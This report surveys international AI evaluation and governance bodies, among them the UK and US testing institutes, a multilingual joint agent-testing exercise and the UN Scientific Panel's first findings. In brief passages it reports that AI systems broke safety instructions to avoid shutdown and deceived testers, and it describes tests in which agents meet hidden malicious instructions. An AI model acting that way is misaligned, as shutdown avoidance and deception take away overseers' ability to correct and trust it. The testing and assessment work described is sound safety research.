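The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It also tests models and works with developers by agreement, but it more openly promotes national interests in its international work. The department gave CAISI its present name in June 2025 and told it to represent American interests abroad and guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

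The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and has the legal powers that AISI lacks. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself, and the Commission can fine companies that break the rules. The AI Office therefore depends less on developers' goodwill. But a developer that expects a test to lead to a fine has reason to involve its lawyers early and share only what the law requires.

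Singapore has no developer comparable to OpenAI or Anthropic, and its AI Safety Institute has found a role in testing methods, especially across languages. It has jointly led two international testing exercises. The institute's *Evaluation Report on "Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains"* describes the later one as aiming for a common approach to multilingual safety testing. A small state can gain influence this way without privileged access to the most advanced models.

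### New names and new priorities

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, seven months after a change of government. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference. In a letter to a parliamentary committee chair, Kyle (2025) explained that it better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse material.

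The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start, and its later work on cyberattacks fits that description. But along with its new name, AISI gained a team on criminal misuse and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science organisation. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* interpreted the partnership as a turn towards the use of frontier AI in defence and national security.

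The American change, five months after Donald Trump returned to office, was a sharper break because the centre's new instructions treated foreign regulation as a threat. In May 2026 NIST also dropped "safety" from the name of its consortium of outside organisations, whose work now includes promoting AI technology developed in the US, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026).

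A minister can redirect an institute like this with a speech or a press release. Dependence on ministers can also bring an institute more money and attention, as it did for AISI under Burnham, who took office in July 2026. Foreign partners still have to plan for the possibility that the next government will want something different.

### The international network

Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) shows that the membership was the same in July 2026.

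After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) highlighted the removal of "safety". By then neither the British nor the American member had that word in its name, and a government that opposes new regulation can more easily support a network devoted to measurement.

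The narrower focus has produced some practical results. NIST published a list of testing practices the members agreed on and questions they had not settled. In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance document, which advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, recording their settings and making results comparable.

Some members have also published their own advice. France's institute recommends that evaluators with limited resources first establish what decision a test will inform, for whom, and which results would change that decision. The same advice would be useful to anyone who commissions a test for a negotiation.

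Some members also cooperate in pairs. In May 2026 the British and Australian institutes signed a memorandum agreeing to track developments in frontier AI together, including its use in cyberattacks, according to ADS Advance's *UK and Australia pact to address fast-moving AI security risks* (2026). They also plan to share research findings.

### A joint testing exercise

The network published initial results from its third joint exercise in July 2025 and a full report in January 2026. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) does not name the models tested, because the teams mainly wanted to learn how to test AI agents. Singapore led work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK on cybersecurity.

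Singapore's part had four steps:

1. Choose the tasks. The teams adapted tasks from public benchmarks, and Kenya wrote ten new ones about fraud. Some tasks openly asked the agent to do something harmful. Others were harmless requests that exposed the agent to a hidden malicious instruction, or that it could easily handle in an unsafe way.
2. Translate them. The institutes translated 156 tasks per language from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. They also translated parts of the software tools that the agents would use.
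3. Run the tests. Singapore ran the main tests itself on two models, a larger closed one (Model A) and a smaller one with openly available weights (Model B).
4. Mark the results. People fluent in each language decided whether the agent had behaved safely. Two other AI models marked the same work, so that the teams could compare their judgements with the human ones.

Model A behaved safely in 46% of tasks on average, ranging from about 33% to 57% depending on the language. Model B averaged 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%. One AI judge disagreed with the human markers on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the other on 23% to 41%. Both judges were usually too lenient, although in Mandarin Chinese they were stricter than the human markers. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so governments that relied on automated marking would get the least reliable results in those languages.

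The Farsi results show how a single score could mislead a delegate about a model's safety. Model B did 8 percentage points better in Farsi than in English on tasks involving sensitive information. The Canadian team looked at what the agents had done and found that they often started harmful tasks in Farsi but could not operate the tools well enough to finish. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves.

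The exercise gives much less evidence on whether different teams would get the same result. Each institute marked its own languages, so differences between markers are mixed up with differences between languages. Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's English marks. The closest thing to a comparison is Model A's overall English score, which is 57.1% in the Canadian team's appendix and 60% in the French team's. That gap is four or five tasks out of 156 and may come from different rounding or exclusions.

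### What the cybersecurity tests taught the teams

In the cybersecurity part, the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two open models on two sets of hacking exercises, one with 40 tasks and the other with 79. They agreed on a common baseline of ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and then each varied different settings. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped with the analysis.

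The choice of benchmark affected the success rate more than any setting did. Rewording the instructions had little effect overall. Removing one tool also had little effect, because the agents usually found a way around it. Running ten attempts instead of five did not reduce the uncertainty much.

Some failures had nothing to do with the models' ability, but an outside reader could not have known this from the final score alone. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment, such as missing files or lost connections, in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In one task, the instructions gave the wrong name for a file, which directly caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail.

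Even the official summary needs checking, because its list of key findings swaps two of the models. The results show that Model E became less accurate at higher temperatures (a setting that makes a model's output more random), while Model F was largely unaffected.

The teams also found that doubling the limit to 5 million tokens produced almost no additional successes. Seah and colleagues warned that this finding might not apply to more capable models, and less than a year later Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached 100 million tokens in AISI's simulated network. The teams' method of checking for diminishing returns before choosing a limit is still useful, though the limit is out of date.

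Testing also becomes harder for poorer countries when it requires larger budgets. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that AISI warned in July 2026 that cheap tests can underestimate a model's cyber abilities and that the most informative tests may be expensive.

### Would a rival government believe the results?

A state institute can combine early access to models with classified knowledge, and it can brief a head of government directly. An outside evaluator would struggle to do either. However, the same closeness to government makes the institute's findings less persuasive abroad.

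A rival could question the institute's independence without accusing its testers of dishonesty, by pointing out that ministers decide which models it tests, when to publish and what to do with the results. DSIT's *AI Security Institute*, the ministerial statement on AISI's new name, called on the "democratic world" to maintain its leadership in AI. A Chinese diplomat could reasonably doubt that an institute with this mission would be neutral about limits on Chinese developers.

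In September 2025 the US testing institute CAISI reported that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, lagged behind American ones in performance and security. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, presented the report as proof of American dominance in AI. The measurements may well have been accurate, but Lutnick's use of them made it easy for Beijing to dismiss them as propaganda.

Defenders of the network can reply that governments can agree on methods without agreeing on policy. Some evidence supports this. The US stayed in the network after its government turned against AI regulation, and NIST published the members' agreed practices. The US is not listed as a participant in the third exercise, but the cybersecurity teams used software that CAISI had written.

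This reply works better for allies than for rivals. China is not a member, so the network has never tested whether its methods work between governments that seriously distrust each other. Governments can also agree on how to run a test but disagree about what to do with the result. Britain and the US, for example, use similar methods but have reached very different conclusions about international rules.

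Even if every EU country counts as represented, the network covers only 35 of the UN's 193 member states. Kenya is the only African member, and there are none from Latin America. Countries outside the network can accept Britain's offer of help, but they would then rely largely on Britain's view of frontier models. Kenya contributed tasks and knowledge of Kiswahili to the third exercise without having to run the main tests, which suggests a less demanding way to take part.

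The network could make joint testing more convincing to outsiders by naming the models it tests. Both models in the cybersecurity tests had open weights, so if the network published their names, a Chinese or Brazilian team could run the same tasks and check the results without anyone's permission. For a closed model such as Mythos Preview, that team would need access from Anthropic or would have to trust AISI's results.

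## Scientific panels that report to governments

A country outside the testing network can turn to a scientific panel instead, although panels don't run their own tests. The two AI panels are the group behind the International AI Safety Report, which the UK government started, and the UN Scientific Panel. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, leads the first and co-chairs the second, but the panels give governments different roles.

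### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023 the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. There, with the support of 28 countries and the EU, it commissioned a report on the scientific understanding of risks from advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio's team presented an interim version at the Seoul summit in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

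Britain alone set the procedures for the *International AI Safety Report*, as Pouget and colleagues point out, and gave the chair full editorial control. Governments take part through advisers. According to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich economies) each nominated one for that edition. Contributors also came from think tanks, universities and testing organisations, including Apollo Research and Concordia AI.

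The advisers can comment on drafts but cannot block them. Ireland's representative thought the interim report's tone was "excessively negative" and published a short dissent in the report. Readers could see that one government disagreed, and the writers did not have to negotiate the wording with Ireland.

The arrangement has weaknesses. The countries behind the interim report were mostly rich, and the writers could use only published sources, which ruled out classified and proprietary data. The report also leaves out the benefits of AI, which many governments care about at least as much as the risks. Because the UK's AI Security Institute supplies much of the secretariat, a rival government could doubt the report for the same reasons it doubts the institute's own tests. Bengio's control of the text partly addresses this concern.

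A yearly report also goes out of date quickly, so the team publishes shorter updates between editions. It issued one on capabilities in October 2025 and another on safeguards and risk management the following month.

### How the UN chose its 40 experts

UN member states took longer to agree on who should pick the experts than on how many there should be. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, a May 2025 draft gave the choice to a committee of 20, with ten members elected by governments and ten appointed by the UN Secretary-General. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* reports that the June draft was less detailed and required the panel's summary report to be non-prescriptive. Under the final text, General Assembly resolution 79/325, the Secretary-General recommends the experts and the Assembly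 appoints them.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres chose 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. They are 19 women and 21 men from all five UN regions, with no more than two from any country. Eight come from African countries and four from Latin America and the Caribbean, two regions that the testing network barely covers.

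The US let the resolution pass without a vote in August 2025 but demanded a recorded vote on the appointments six months later. Its representative called the panel a "significant overreach" and warned the UN not to stifle technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly appointed the 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the US in voting against. Their terms run from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member's alleged ties to state institutions. The other 72 member states did not vote.

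The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. On 3 March the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

Members of the UN's AI panel serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. Independence from companies and from the UN itself is harder to secure. Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank) that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Oweke adds that member states did not want to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies because they feared that UN bodies competing for money and mandates would try to steer the panel.

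That office coordinates the secretariat. Nine rapporteurs from UN agencies and departments and three editors from the United Nations University also supported the first report. The editors answer to the panel on content. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund provided the money and in-kind support, so losing one or two donors could be a serious problem.

### What the panel found

The panel wrote its preliminary report after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The United Nations report covers everything from farming to children's toys. Several of its findings bear directly on what governments might negotiate:

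- AI abilities are growing faster than anyone's capacity to measure them. On GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science, the best score rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95%. The companies under evaluation design most of the methods for testing safety.
- Computing power is highly concentrated. In 2025 the US had 75% of the capacity of the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, China had 15%, and the rest of the world shared 10%.
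- Developers lack reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.
- AI already does serious harm. In 11 countries of the global South, people have turned images of an estimated 1.2 million children into sexual deepfakes.
- Most languages get much worse service. A machine translation into Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak, told a patient that the drip contained insecticides instead of antibiotics.

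The panel also says it does not know how much easier AI makes it for private groups to cause a pandemic, or whether gains on individual tasks will raise the productivity of whole economies.

The members had to write fast, and some passages are inconsistent as a result. They cite a fall of roughly 15% in the relative employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI, and Danish data showing almost no effect. They treat this contrast in one place as evidence that institutions shape the outcome, but say elsewhere that research allows no clear conclusion about the labour market. The second statement is safer, since the American figure covers only that age group and the contrast may partly reflect who the researchers studied.

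METR measured the time horizons, Epoch AI analysed and charted the trend, and the panel adapted Epoch AI's chart for the report that reached diplomats. The chart shows the doubling time of the horizons falling from 6.6 months to 4.6 months after October 2024. Neither the caption nor the report's summary gives the success rate used to define the horizons.

The two panels are also less independent than they look. The UN panel's members cite the International AI Safety Report repeatedly, including on the evidence dilemma. An adviser who finds a claim in both should check whether the UN panel took it from the earlier report before presenting it as independently confirmed.

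### Science that shades into advice

The resolution asks for assessments that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it. In practice, the panel found it hard to avoid making recommendations, though many scientists would agree with the ones it made. The members write that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and that the most urgent shift in governance is to regulate how systems persuade people as well as what they produce.

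A few passages also favour the UN. The panel starts from the premise that the UN is the foremost forum for risks of this scale. It calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between developers, governments and scientists, and says a global AI fund proposed by the Secretary-General may help. The members could have reached these views without pressure from UN staff, but the passages add little to the science, and a government that already suspects the UN of overreach will notice them.

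The members claim "broad" agreement rather than unanimity, and none has to endorse every point. This lets 40 people from very different backgrounds publish within months, but it hides who disagreed about what. In February, the UK had asked the members to agree on and publish rules for handling differences of opinion.

### From publication to debate in five days

The events of July 2026 were the first full test of how the panel's work reaches governments.

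On 1 July Guterres and the two co-chairs launched the report in New York. Guterres introduced the panel as the first global and fully independent scientific body of its kind, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). Mila reports that the co-chairs described the report as a common baseline for governments everywhere.

The Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July. All 193 UN member states could attend, and 163 sent delegations, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) reports more than 170 countries in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, perhaps because it counted differently.

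The panel had one hour to present its work, straight after the opening ceremony, according to the programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Two hours of government speeches followed, then an hour for companies, researchers and civil society. In the afternoon, participants split into thematic sessions. Speakers from the floor had to sign up in advance, according to a United Nations transcript of one of these sessions. Delegations had only five days to read a 58-page report and clear a position with their capitals, so many of the speeches probably drew little on it.

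Officials also made the evidence sound firmer than the panel had. In a press release from the United Nations (2026), Amandeep Singh Gill, whose UN office coordinates the secretariat, called the panel's findings on unequal benefits "independently verified", although the panel reviews existing research and had verified nothing itself. Egriselda López, who co-chaired the Dialogue, told delegates that "we already have the scientific evidence", according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, even though the panel had just told them how much evidence was missing.

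### What the delegates took up

After the meeting, López and her Estonian co-chair, Rein Tammsaar, published a summary with four areas of "emerging convergence". The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets them out. Comparing the summary with the panel's report gives a rough idea of which parts of the report it kept.

| What the panel reported | What appears in the four areas of convergence |
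|---|---|
| Countries need the capacity to shape AI, and access to it is not enough | Almost the same point, in similar words |
| Computing power, data and skills are unevenly spread | A call for investment, partnerships and access to technology |
| AI harms children and threatens human rights | A call to protect both throughout the AI life cycle |
| Talks on AI are piecemeal, and the UN could host a permanent platform | Praise for the UN as a distinctive place to meet |
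| Abilities are outrunning measurement, and outsiders cannot check companies' safety tests | Nothing specific |
| AI systems can deceive testers, and control over autonomous agents is unreliable | Nothing specific |

The last two rows contain most of the findings that rest on technical monitoring. Delegates may well have raised these findings, since the list covers only points on which the co-chairs saw governments moving toward agreement. But anyone who read only the four areas would not learn that scientists had warned about losing control of AI.

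The panel may not deserve much credit for the top four rows either. Developing countries had pressed for capacity-building throughout the 2025 negotiations, and their spokesman did so again when the Assembly adopted the resolution, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. In February 2026, China asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". The report gave these governments a scientific source to cite for a position they already held.

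Consultations before the Dialogue had shown the same split. Governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The governments' choice makes sense because a ministry with no AI engineers can use training and computing power immediately but can do very little about a model that deceives its testers in California. In its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress on commitments governments had already made.

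The two priorities overlap more than the ranking suggests. To build capacity, the panel proposes national and regional AI safety institutes and placements for regulators. It also notes that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data. A testing organisation that offered to train local evaluators to test models in languages such as Hausa or Quechua would therefore be working on both priorities. Most missions would probably be more receptive to that offer than to a warning about loss of control.

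The permanent representatives of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will co-chair the next Dialogue in New York on 3–4 May 2027. The UN has scheduled it back to back with a forum on science and technology for development, which will probably keep capacity-building high on the agenda. The panel's first comprehensive report should be ready by then.

Until then, thematic briefs could keep delegates up to date. The panel can publish them at any time. Possible subjects include the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments. None of the listed subjects is about AI agents or loss of control, though the list is not exhaustive. Oweke cautions that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report.

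### Should governments approve the text?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the best-known example of combining scientific assessment with diplomacy. Its member governments help define what its scientists study, comment on drafts, and approve the summary line by line, but the scientists remain responsible for the underlying assessment. Line-by-line approval makes it awkward for a government to later call a sentence false after accepting it in public.

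In May 2025, while UN member states were still negotiating, *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested a faster version of this system. The design, from Oxford's AI governance initiative, had two separate bodies. A committee of 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to industry or government would write the annual report with help from four working groups, and a council of 40 states would review it. States could add dissenting footnotes and change the wording, with each amendment requiring a two-thirds vote. If they failed to reach consensus on the final report, they could approve it by the same majority.

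| | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel | Oxford proposal | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments' role in the text | Nominate advisers, who comment | No formal role in drafting | Amend it and add footnotes | Approve the summary line by line |
| Who has the last word | The chair | The panel | The council of states | Governments, for the summary |
| Time between main reports | About a year | A year | A year | Five to seven years |

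The case for the Oxford design is that states are more likely to act on findings they have helped to approve. A two-thirds rule would also stop a single government from holding up the report, as one could under the IPCC's consensus procedure. For example, the US alone could not have vetoed a sentence about American companies under a two-thirds rule.

Richer countries would dislike the council partly because of how its votes would be divided. On a council of 40, a two-thirds majority is 27 votes. If seats matched UN membership, developing countries would hold about 28 and could rewrite the report without other countries' support whenever they voted together. They would rarely agree on every point, since they range from Singapore to some of the world's poorest states. But any 14 governments could block approval. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted a modest channel for governments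 to give the panel administrative guidance, and the global North fervently opposed any opening for political influence.

The UN set up its panel without a council, and the early evidence mostly supports that choice. The panel reported just under four months after its first meeting, and the warnings about deception and loss of control stayed in the report. The Dialogue's co-chairs did not list those findings among the areas of convergence in Geneva, so a council with the power to amend the report might have weakened or removed them. Going without a council does not seem to have lost the panel American support either, because the US objected to the UN taking on the subject at all.

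The dissenting footnotes are worth reconsidering, however, because they would show where governments disagree without giving anyone a veto, much as Ireland's dissent did in 2024. The panel could add them without changing its mandate by inviting states to comment on a draft and printing their objections.

### One institution or several?

Pouget and colleagues argued in 2024 that no single institution could do the whole job, because the requirements conflict. Including every country slows the work, and covering all their concerns makes the report harder to follow. Relying on peer-reviewed research leaves out the newest results, many of which companies keep private.

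They therefore proposed two reports, with the UN producing the slower and more political one. They considered three hosts for the faster report on advanced AI. The network of government testing institutes was the natural successor to the British effort, but its future was uncertain. The OECD had done similar work well, but most countries are not members. The International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies, was less associated with geopolitical disputes but had weaker funding.

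None of the three has become dominant. The International AI Safety Report remains close to the British government, and the UN has built its own quick, scientist-led panel. Pouget and colleagues warned against such a panel because they thought a purely technical UN process might weaken the content on risk and still fail to win the political support that comes from involving every state.

The first half of that warning has not come true so far, since the panel says plainly in its summary that the gap between AI's abilities and risk management could lead to catastrophic outcomes. The second half is harder to judge, because the vote of 117 to 2 shows strong support for a new body, but one of the two countries that voted against it hosts most of the world's AI computing power.

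A sceptic could reply that two overlapping reports waste scarce experts' time and let each government quote the one it prefers. Morse and colleagues also implicitly disagreed with the 2024 argument, since their two-body design was meant to give one organisation both speed and political support. Robert Trager helped to write both papers. The second can be read as an attempt to make the best of states' earlier decision, in September 2024, to create a single independent panel.

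For now, the benefits of having two reports seem to outweigh the drawbacks. If American opposition weakened the UN panel, or a British government lost interest in the International AI Safety Report, the other would still exist. The main drawback is their shared leadership. Pouget and colleagues recommended sharing some experts so that the reports would complement each other, but Bengio leads both, so an attack on his judgement would damage both.

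### Independence without rules

Oweke asks whether the panel can stay independent and still have authority with governments. He warns that government interference would damage its scientific credibility, while complete isolation would make its findings irrelevant to policy.

His most practical criticism is about procedure. In the climate panel and its biodiversity equivalent, a plenary of all member states sets the rules for handling conflicts of interest, reviewing drafts and settling disputes. The UN could not agree on such rules for AI and adopted a vague resolution instead. The AI panel's co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs therefore have to write the rules and apply them, with members who mostly meet online and have little experience of UN politics.

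The vagueness may have saved time, since a plenary of 193 states could have spent a year on the rules alone, and it has left the panel free to choose its own methods and formats. But it also lets a government that dislikes a finding attack the process behind it. Published rules would be an easy defence, particularly rules on how members with jobs at technology companies handle sections about their employers. Oweke thinks the decisions the panel makes before its first annual report will determine whether governments treat it as an authority.

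Most of the current data on frontier models belongs to private companies, and resolution 79/325 gives the panel no power to demand it. The panel's reports will therefore depend on what developers disclose and on what testers such as METR are allowed to publish, even under better rules and regardless of who approves the text.

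## Research institutes that advise and train diplomats

Advisory institutes can give diplomats more time than the UN panel, which had one hour in Geneva to explain its findings to delegations from 163 countries. An institute can spend an afternoon with a single mission, months before a meeting, and answer its diplomats' questions. These institutes have little capacity to test frontier models themselves. They read what METR, Epoch AI and the government institutes publish, turn it into courses and briefings, and help researchers find the right officials at the right time. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance in Geneva is a useful example, partly because its founders published a frank review of their first year.

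### The Simon Institute

Konrad Seifert and Maxime Stauffer founded the institute in 2021 to help the UN system reduce global catastrophic risks, such as engineered pandemics. They named it after Herbert Simon, an American political scientist who studied how people make decisions with limited time and information. At first they avoided specializing in one threat because they thought a general approach suited the UN better and would make them look less partisan. In 2023 they narrowed the work to AI.

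The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance briefs and trains diplomats, according to Digital Watch's 2025 profile of the same name, which seems to rely on the institute's own account. Permanent missions in Geneva can take a three-part briefing series on AI governance, and missions in New York can take courses in English or French. The institute also gives live demonstrations of AI systems and briefings on narrower subjects such as compute governance (regulating AI through the chips it needs) and benefit-sharing. It has run workshops for negotiators of the UN Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, and it supports individual officials privately.

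Diplomats probably remember live demonstrations best, but a demonstration can easily mislead them. If a model completes a task half the time and attempts are independent, a presenter who tries three times has an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) of at least one success. Diplomats who see only that success may assume the model always works. Even at Claude Mythos Preview's 3 in 10 success rate in the simulated network attack, five attempts would produce at least one success 83% of the time. The presenter can avoid this problem by saying how many attempts were made and how many failed.

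Courses also lose their effect as diplomats move to new postings. If a posting lasts four years, about a quarter of the diplomats an institute has trained will leave the city each year, so it has to keep teaching the same material just to maintain the number there who know it.

### One workshop, from request to result

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance described several early projects in its 2022 review. The easiest to follow from beginning to end is a workshop on global catastrophic risks, held before the institute specialised in AI.

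1. The request. Clarissa Rios Rojas of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research centre at Cambridge, wanted to bring researchers together with people who work on disarmament and disaster risk. She asked the institute to help develop a series of workshops.
2. The preparation. The two organisations designed the sessions together. The institute contributed its knowledge of what international officials were working on and which terms they used.
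3. The event. About 30 people met online for two days. Half were researchers, and half worked on risk management in international organisations.
4. The immediate result. Participants reported that they had found new opportunities to work together. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council said they wanted to understand these risks better.
5. The later result. The institute and the UN office wrote a report together on hazards that could escalate, which discusses how AI may soon drive many of them.

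The client was a research centre rather than a diplomatic mission, and the work mainly produced relationships. The workshop may have led to the joint report, but the UN office might have found another co-author anyway. The public documents don't establish that the workshop led to the report, and they don't identify any negotiated text that changed as a result.

Another project showed that it can be hard to get diplomats to attend training. The institute built a three-hour exercise in which participants would manage an imaginary pandemic, but many diplomats could not spare the time, and many would have needed security clearance to take part. The founders concluded that they should bring their material to the missions and existing training programmes instead of inviting diplomats to their own sessions. The later briefing series for missions is consistent with this conclusion.

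The founders also found that many officials understood probabilities less well than expected. Some asked why they should worry about unlikely events when so much that was already happening seemed dangerous. To brief these officials on loss of control, an institute first has to answer that question.

### Following a text through its drafts

The institute's work on AI negotiations began with the Global Digital Compact, the September 2024 UN agreement in which states decided to create the panel and the Dialogue. When a first draft came out that spring, the institute wrote a seven-page response. The forum post *Release of UN's draft related to the governance of AI* reproduced figures from the response and recommended it to readers who wanted to understand the UN's role. The post's author had already spent a couple of hours trying to understand the subject, and a busy delegate would have had the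 same difficulty.

The institute also responded to later drafts. In 2025 it published a report on how states could structure the two new bodies, and it held workshops for negotiators at the same stage. For example, a workshop could have asked delegates to work out which countries would gain if a committee of 20 chose the panel's experts, as in the May 2025 draft, before they had to take a position.

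Advising diplomats takes very little testing capacity, but it requires someone who reads every draft and knows which delegations care about which clause. An evaluator such as METR would have to hire new people to do it.

### UNIDIR's centre for AI and security

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), a research institute within the UN system, can work on military AI, which is outside the UN Scientific Panel's remit. On 17 June 2026, UNIDIR launched a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security in Geneva. UNIDIR's *A new home for AI governance* (2026) lists research on AI agents and on risks that cross from cyberattacks into biosecurity among the centre's first priorities. The centre also plans guidance for governments writing national AI and defence strategies.

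UNIDIR announced an event on the centre's first six months on 18 November 2026. Its record by that point consisted mostly of meetings and projects it had started:

- The centre opened the day before UNIDIR's two-day conference on AI, security and ethics, which brought diplomats together with companies and research laboratories.
- In October, with Switzerland and Pakistan as partners, it launched a forum on AI and security in New York. WAM's *UN to launch forum on AI in international peace and security* (2026) describes it as the only forum of its kind in the UN system.
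- It was developing guidelines for companies that make military AI, jointly with the UN human rights office.
- It was also writing a lexicon, because governments and companies use words such as "autonomy" and "safety" in very different ways.
- It had begun work on how armed groups could misuse AI.

According to Arab 48's *تحذيرات من فقدان السيطرة البشرية* (2026), the forum is open to institutions rather than individuals, it cannot bind states, and the guidelines for companies will be voluntary. Microsoft, Hitachi America and others who preferred not to be named are contributing to the guidelines. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, was vague about what the forum would do, according to *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*, an Associated Press report on Boston 25 News.

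Six months is too short to judge a centre like this, and some of its work is older than the centre. For example, UNIDIR held an earlier edition of the conference shortly before a deadline for states and other groups to send the UN Secretary-General their views on military AI. The timing was good because a ministry is more likely to use a briefing when it already has to write something on the subject.

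The lexicon may prove the most useful of these projects for people who work with measurements, because two delegations that define "autonomy" differently could accept the same test result and still disagree about whether a system had crossed a threshold.

### A university lab and a matching service

The Oxford AI Diplomacy Lab, led by Reed Schuler and Lucia Velasco, is a new programme in the Oxford AI Governance Initiative. It is aimed mainly at senior officials and governments running a diplomatic process, whereas the Simon Institute's courses are for missions in general. The initiative mentions briefings and round tables, as well as peer networks that connect officials with one another and with technical experts. The lab also studies what a workable agreement on AI might look like and what states would need to reach one.

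The Global Dialogue illustrates why governments might want such a service. Its co-chairs change between meetings. Saint Kitts and Nevis, which will co-chair the second, has about 50,000 people and presumably a very small mission. Someone has to pass on what the first co-chairs learned about other countries' positions, and a university can do this without a seat in the negotiation.

The trusted-spaces project has the narrower job of matching diplomats in Geneva with scientists. UN University's Centre for Policy Research (UNU-CPR) runs it with the Geneva Science-Policy Interface, which is based at the University of Geneva. According to UNU-CPR's *Trusted Spaces for Science, Technology and Diplomacy* (2025), diplomats have no structured access to expertise, scientists don't know how to enter diplomatic processes, and scientists' findings rarely arrive in time.

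The project addresses this through informal exchanges and invitation-only briefings, many of which build on short summaries by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board. In May 2026, for example, the board published a brief on AI deception, and in June the project held a briefing called "When AI Misleads". It held another that month on how to verify frontier AI models. A diplomat who attended both would have been much better prepared for the UN panel's report on 1 July.

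Only these two of the seven past briefings were about frontier AI. Others covered subjects such as carbon removal, neurotechnology and quantum computing, and the AI briefing planned for November 2026 was about farming and food. This breadth gives diplomats less reason to suspect that the organisers are promoting one cause. But the project can't follow an AI negotiation from draft to draft as the Simon Institute does.

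### Who appoints, pays and supervises

| | Simon Institute | UNIDIR's centre | Oxford AI Diplomacy Lab | Trusted-spaces project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the staff | The institute, under its own board | UNIDIR, whose director the UN Secretary-General appoints | The University of Oxford | UN University and the Geneva Science-Policy Interface |
| Who pays | Mostly foundations | Governments, including rival ones | Its public description names no funder | Its public description gives no budget |
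| What access it has | Published research and contacts in AI companies | Published research, and what governments and companies share with it | Published research and private talks with officials | Scientists' expertise and the advisory board's briefs |
| Whom it answers to | Its board and, in practice, its funders | UNIDIR's director and, through him, the UN | The university | The two organisations |

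None of the four has the access to unreleased models that METR or AISI can get, but they do have access to officials. That access is also valuable, but it constrains them, because an institute that embarrassed a mission would probably not be invited back.

Geiss said that UNIDIR's centre had received money from all five major nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. The US contribution is surprising, because the US had voted against the members of the UN Scientific Panel only months earlier. It may see less danger in a small research centre than in a panel that assesses American companies, or it may want to know what its rivals are saying. Having all five as funders would make it harder for a Chinese or Russian delegate to dismiss the centre as a Western project.

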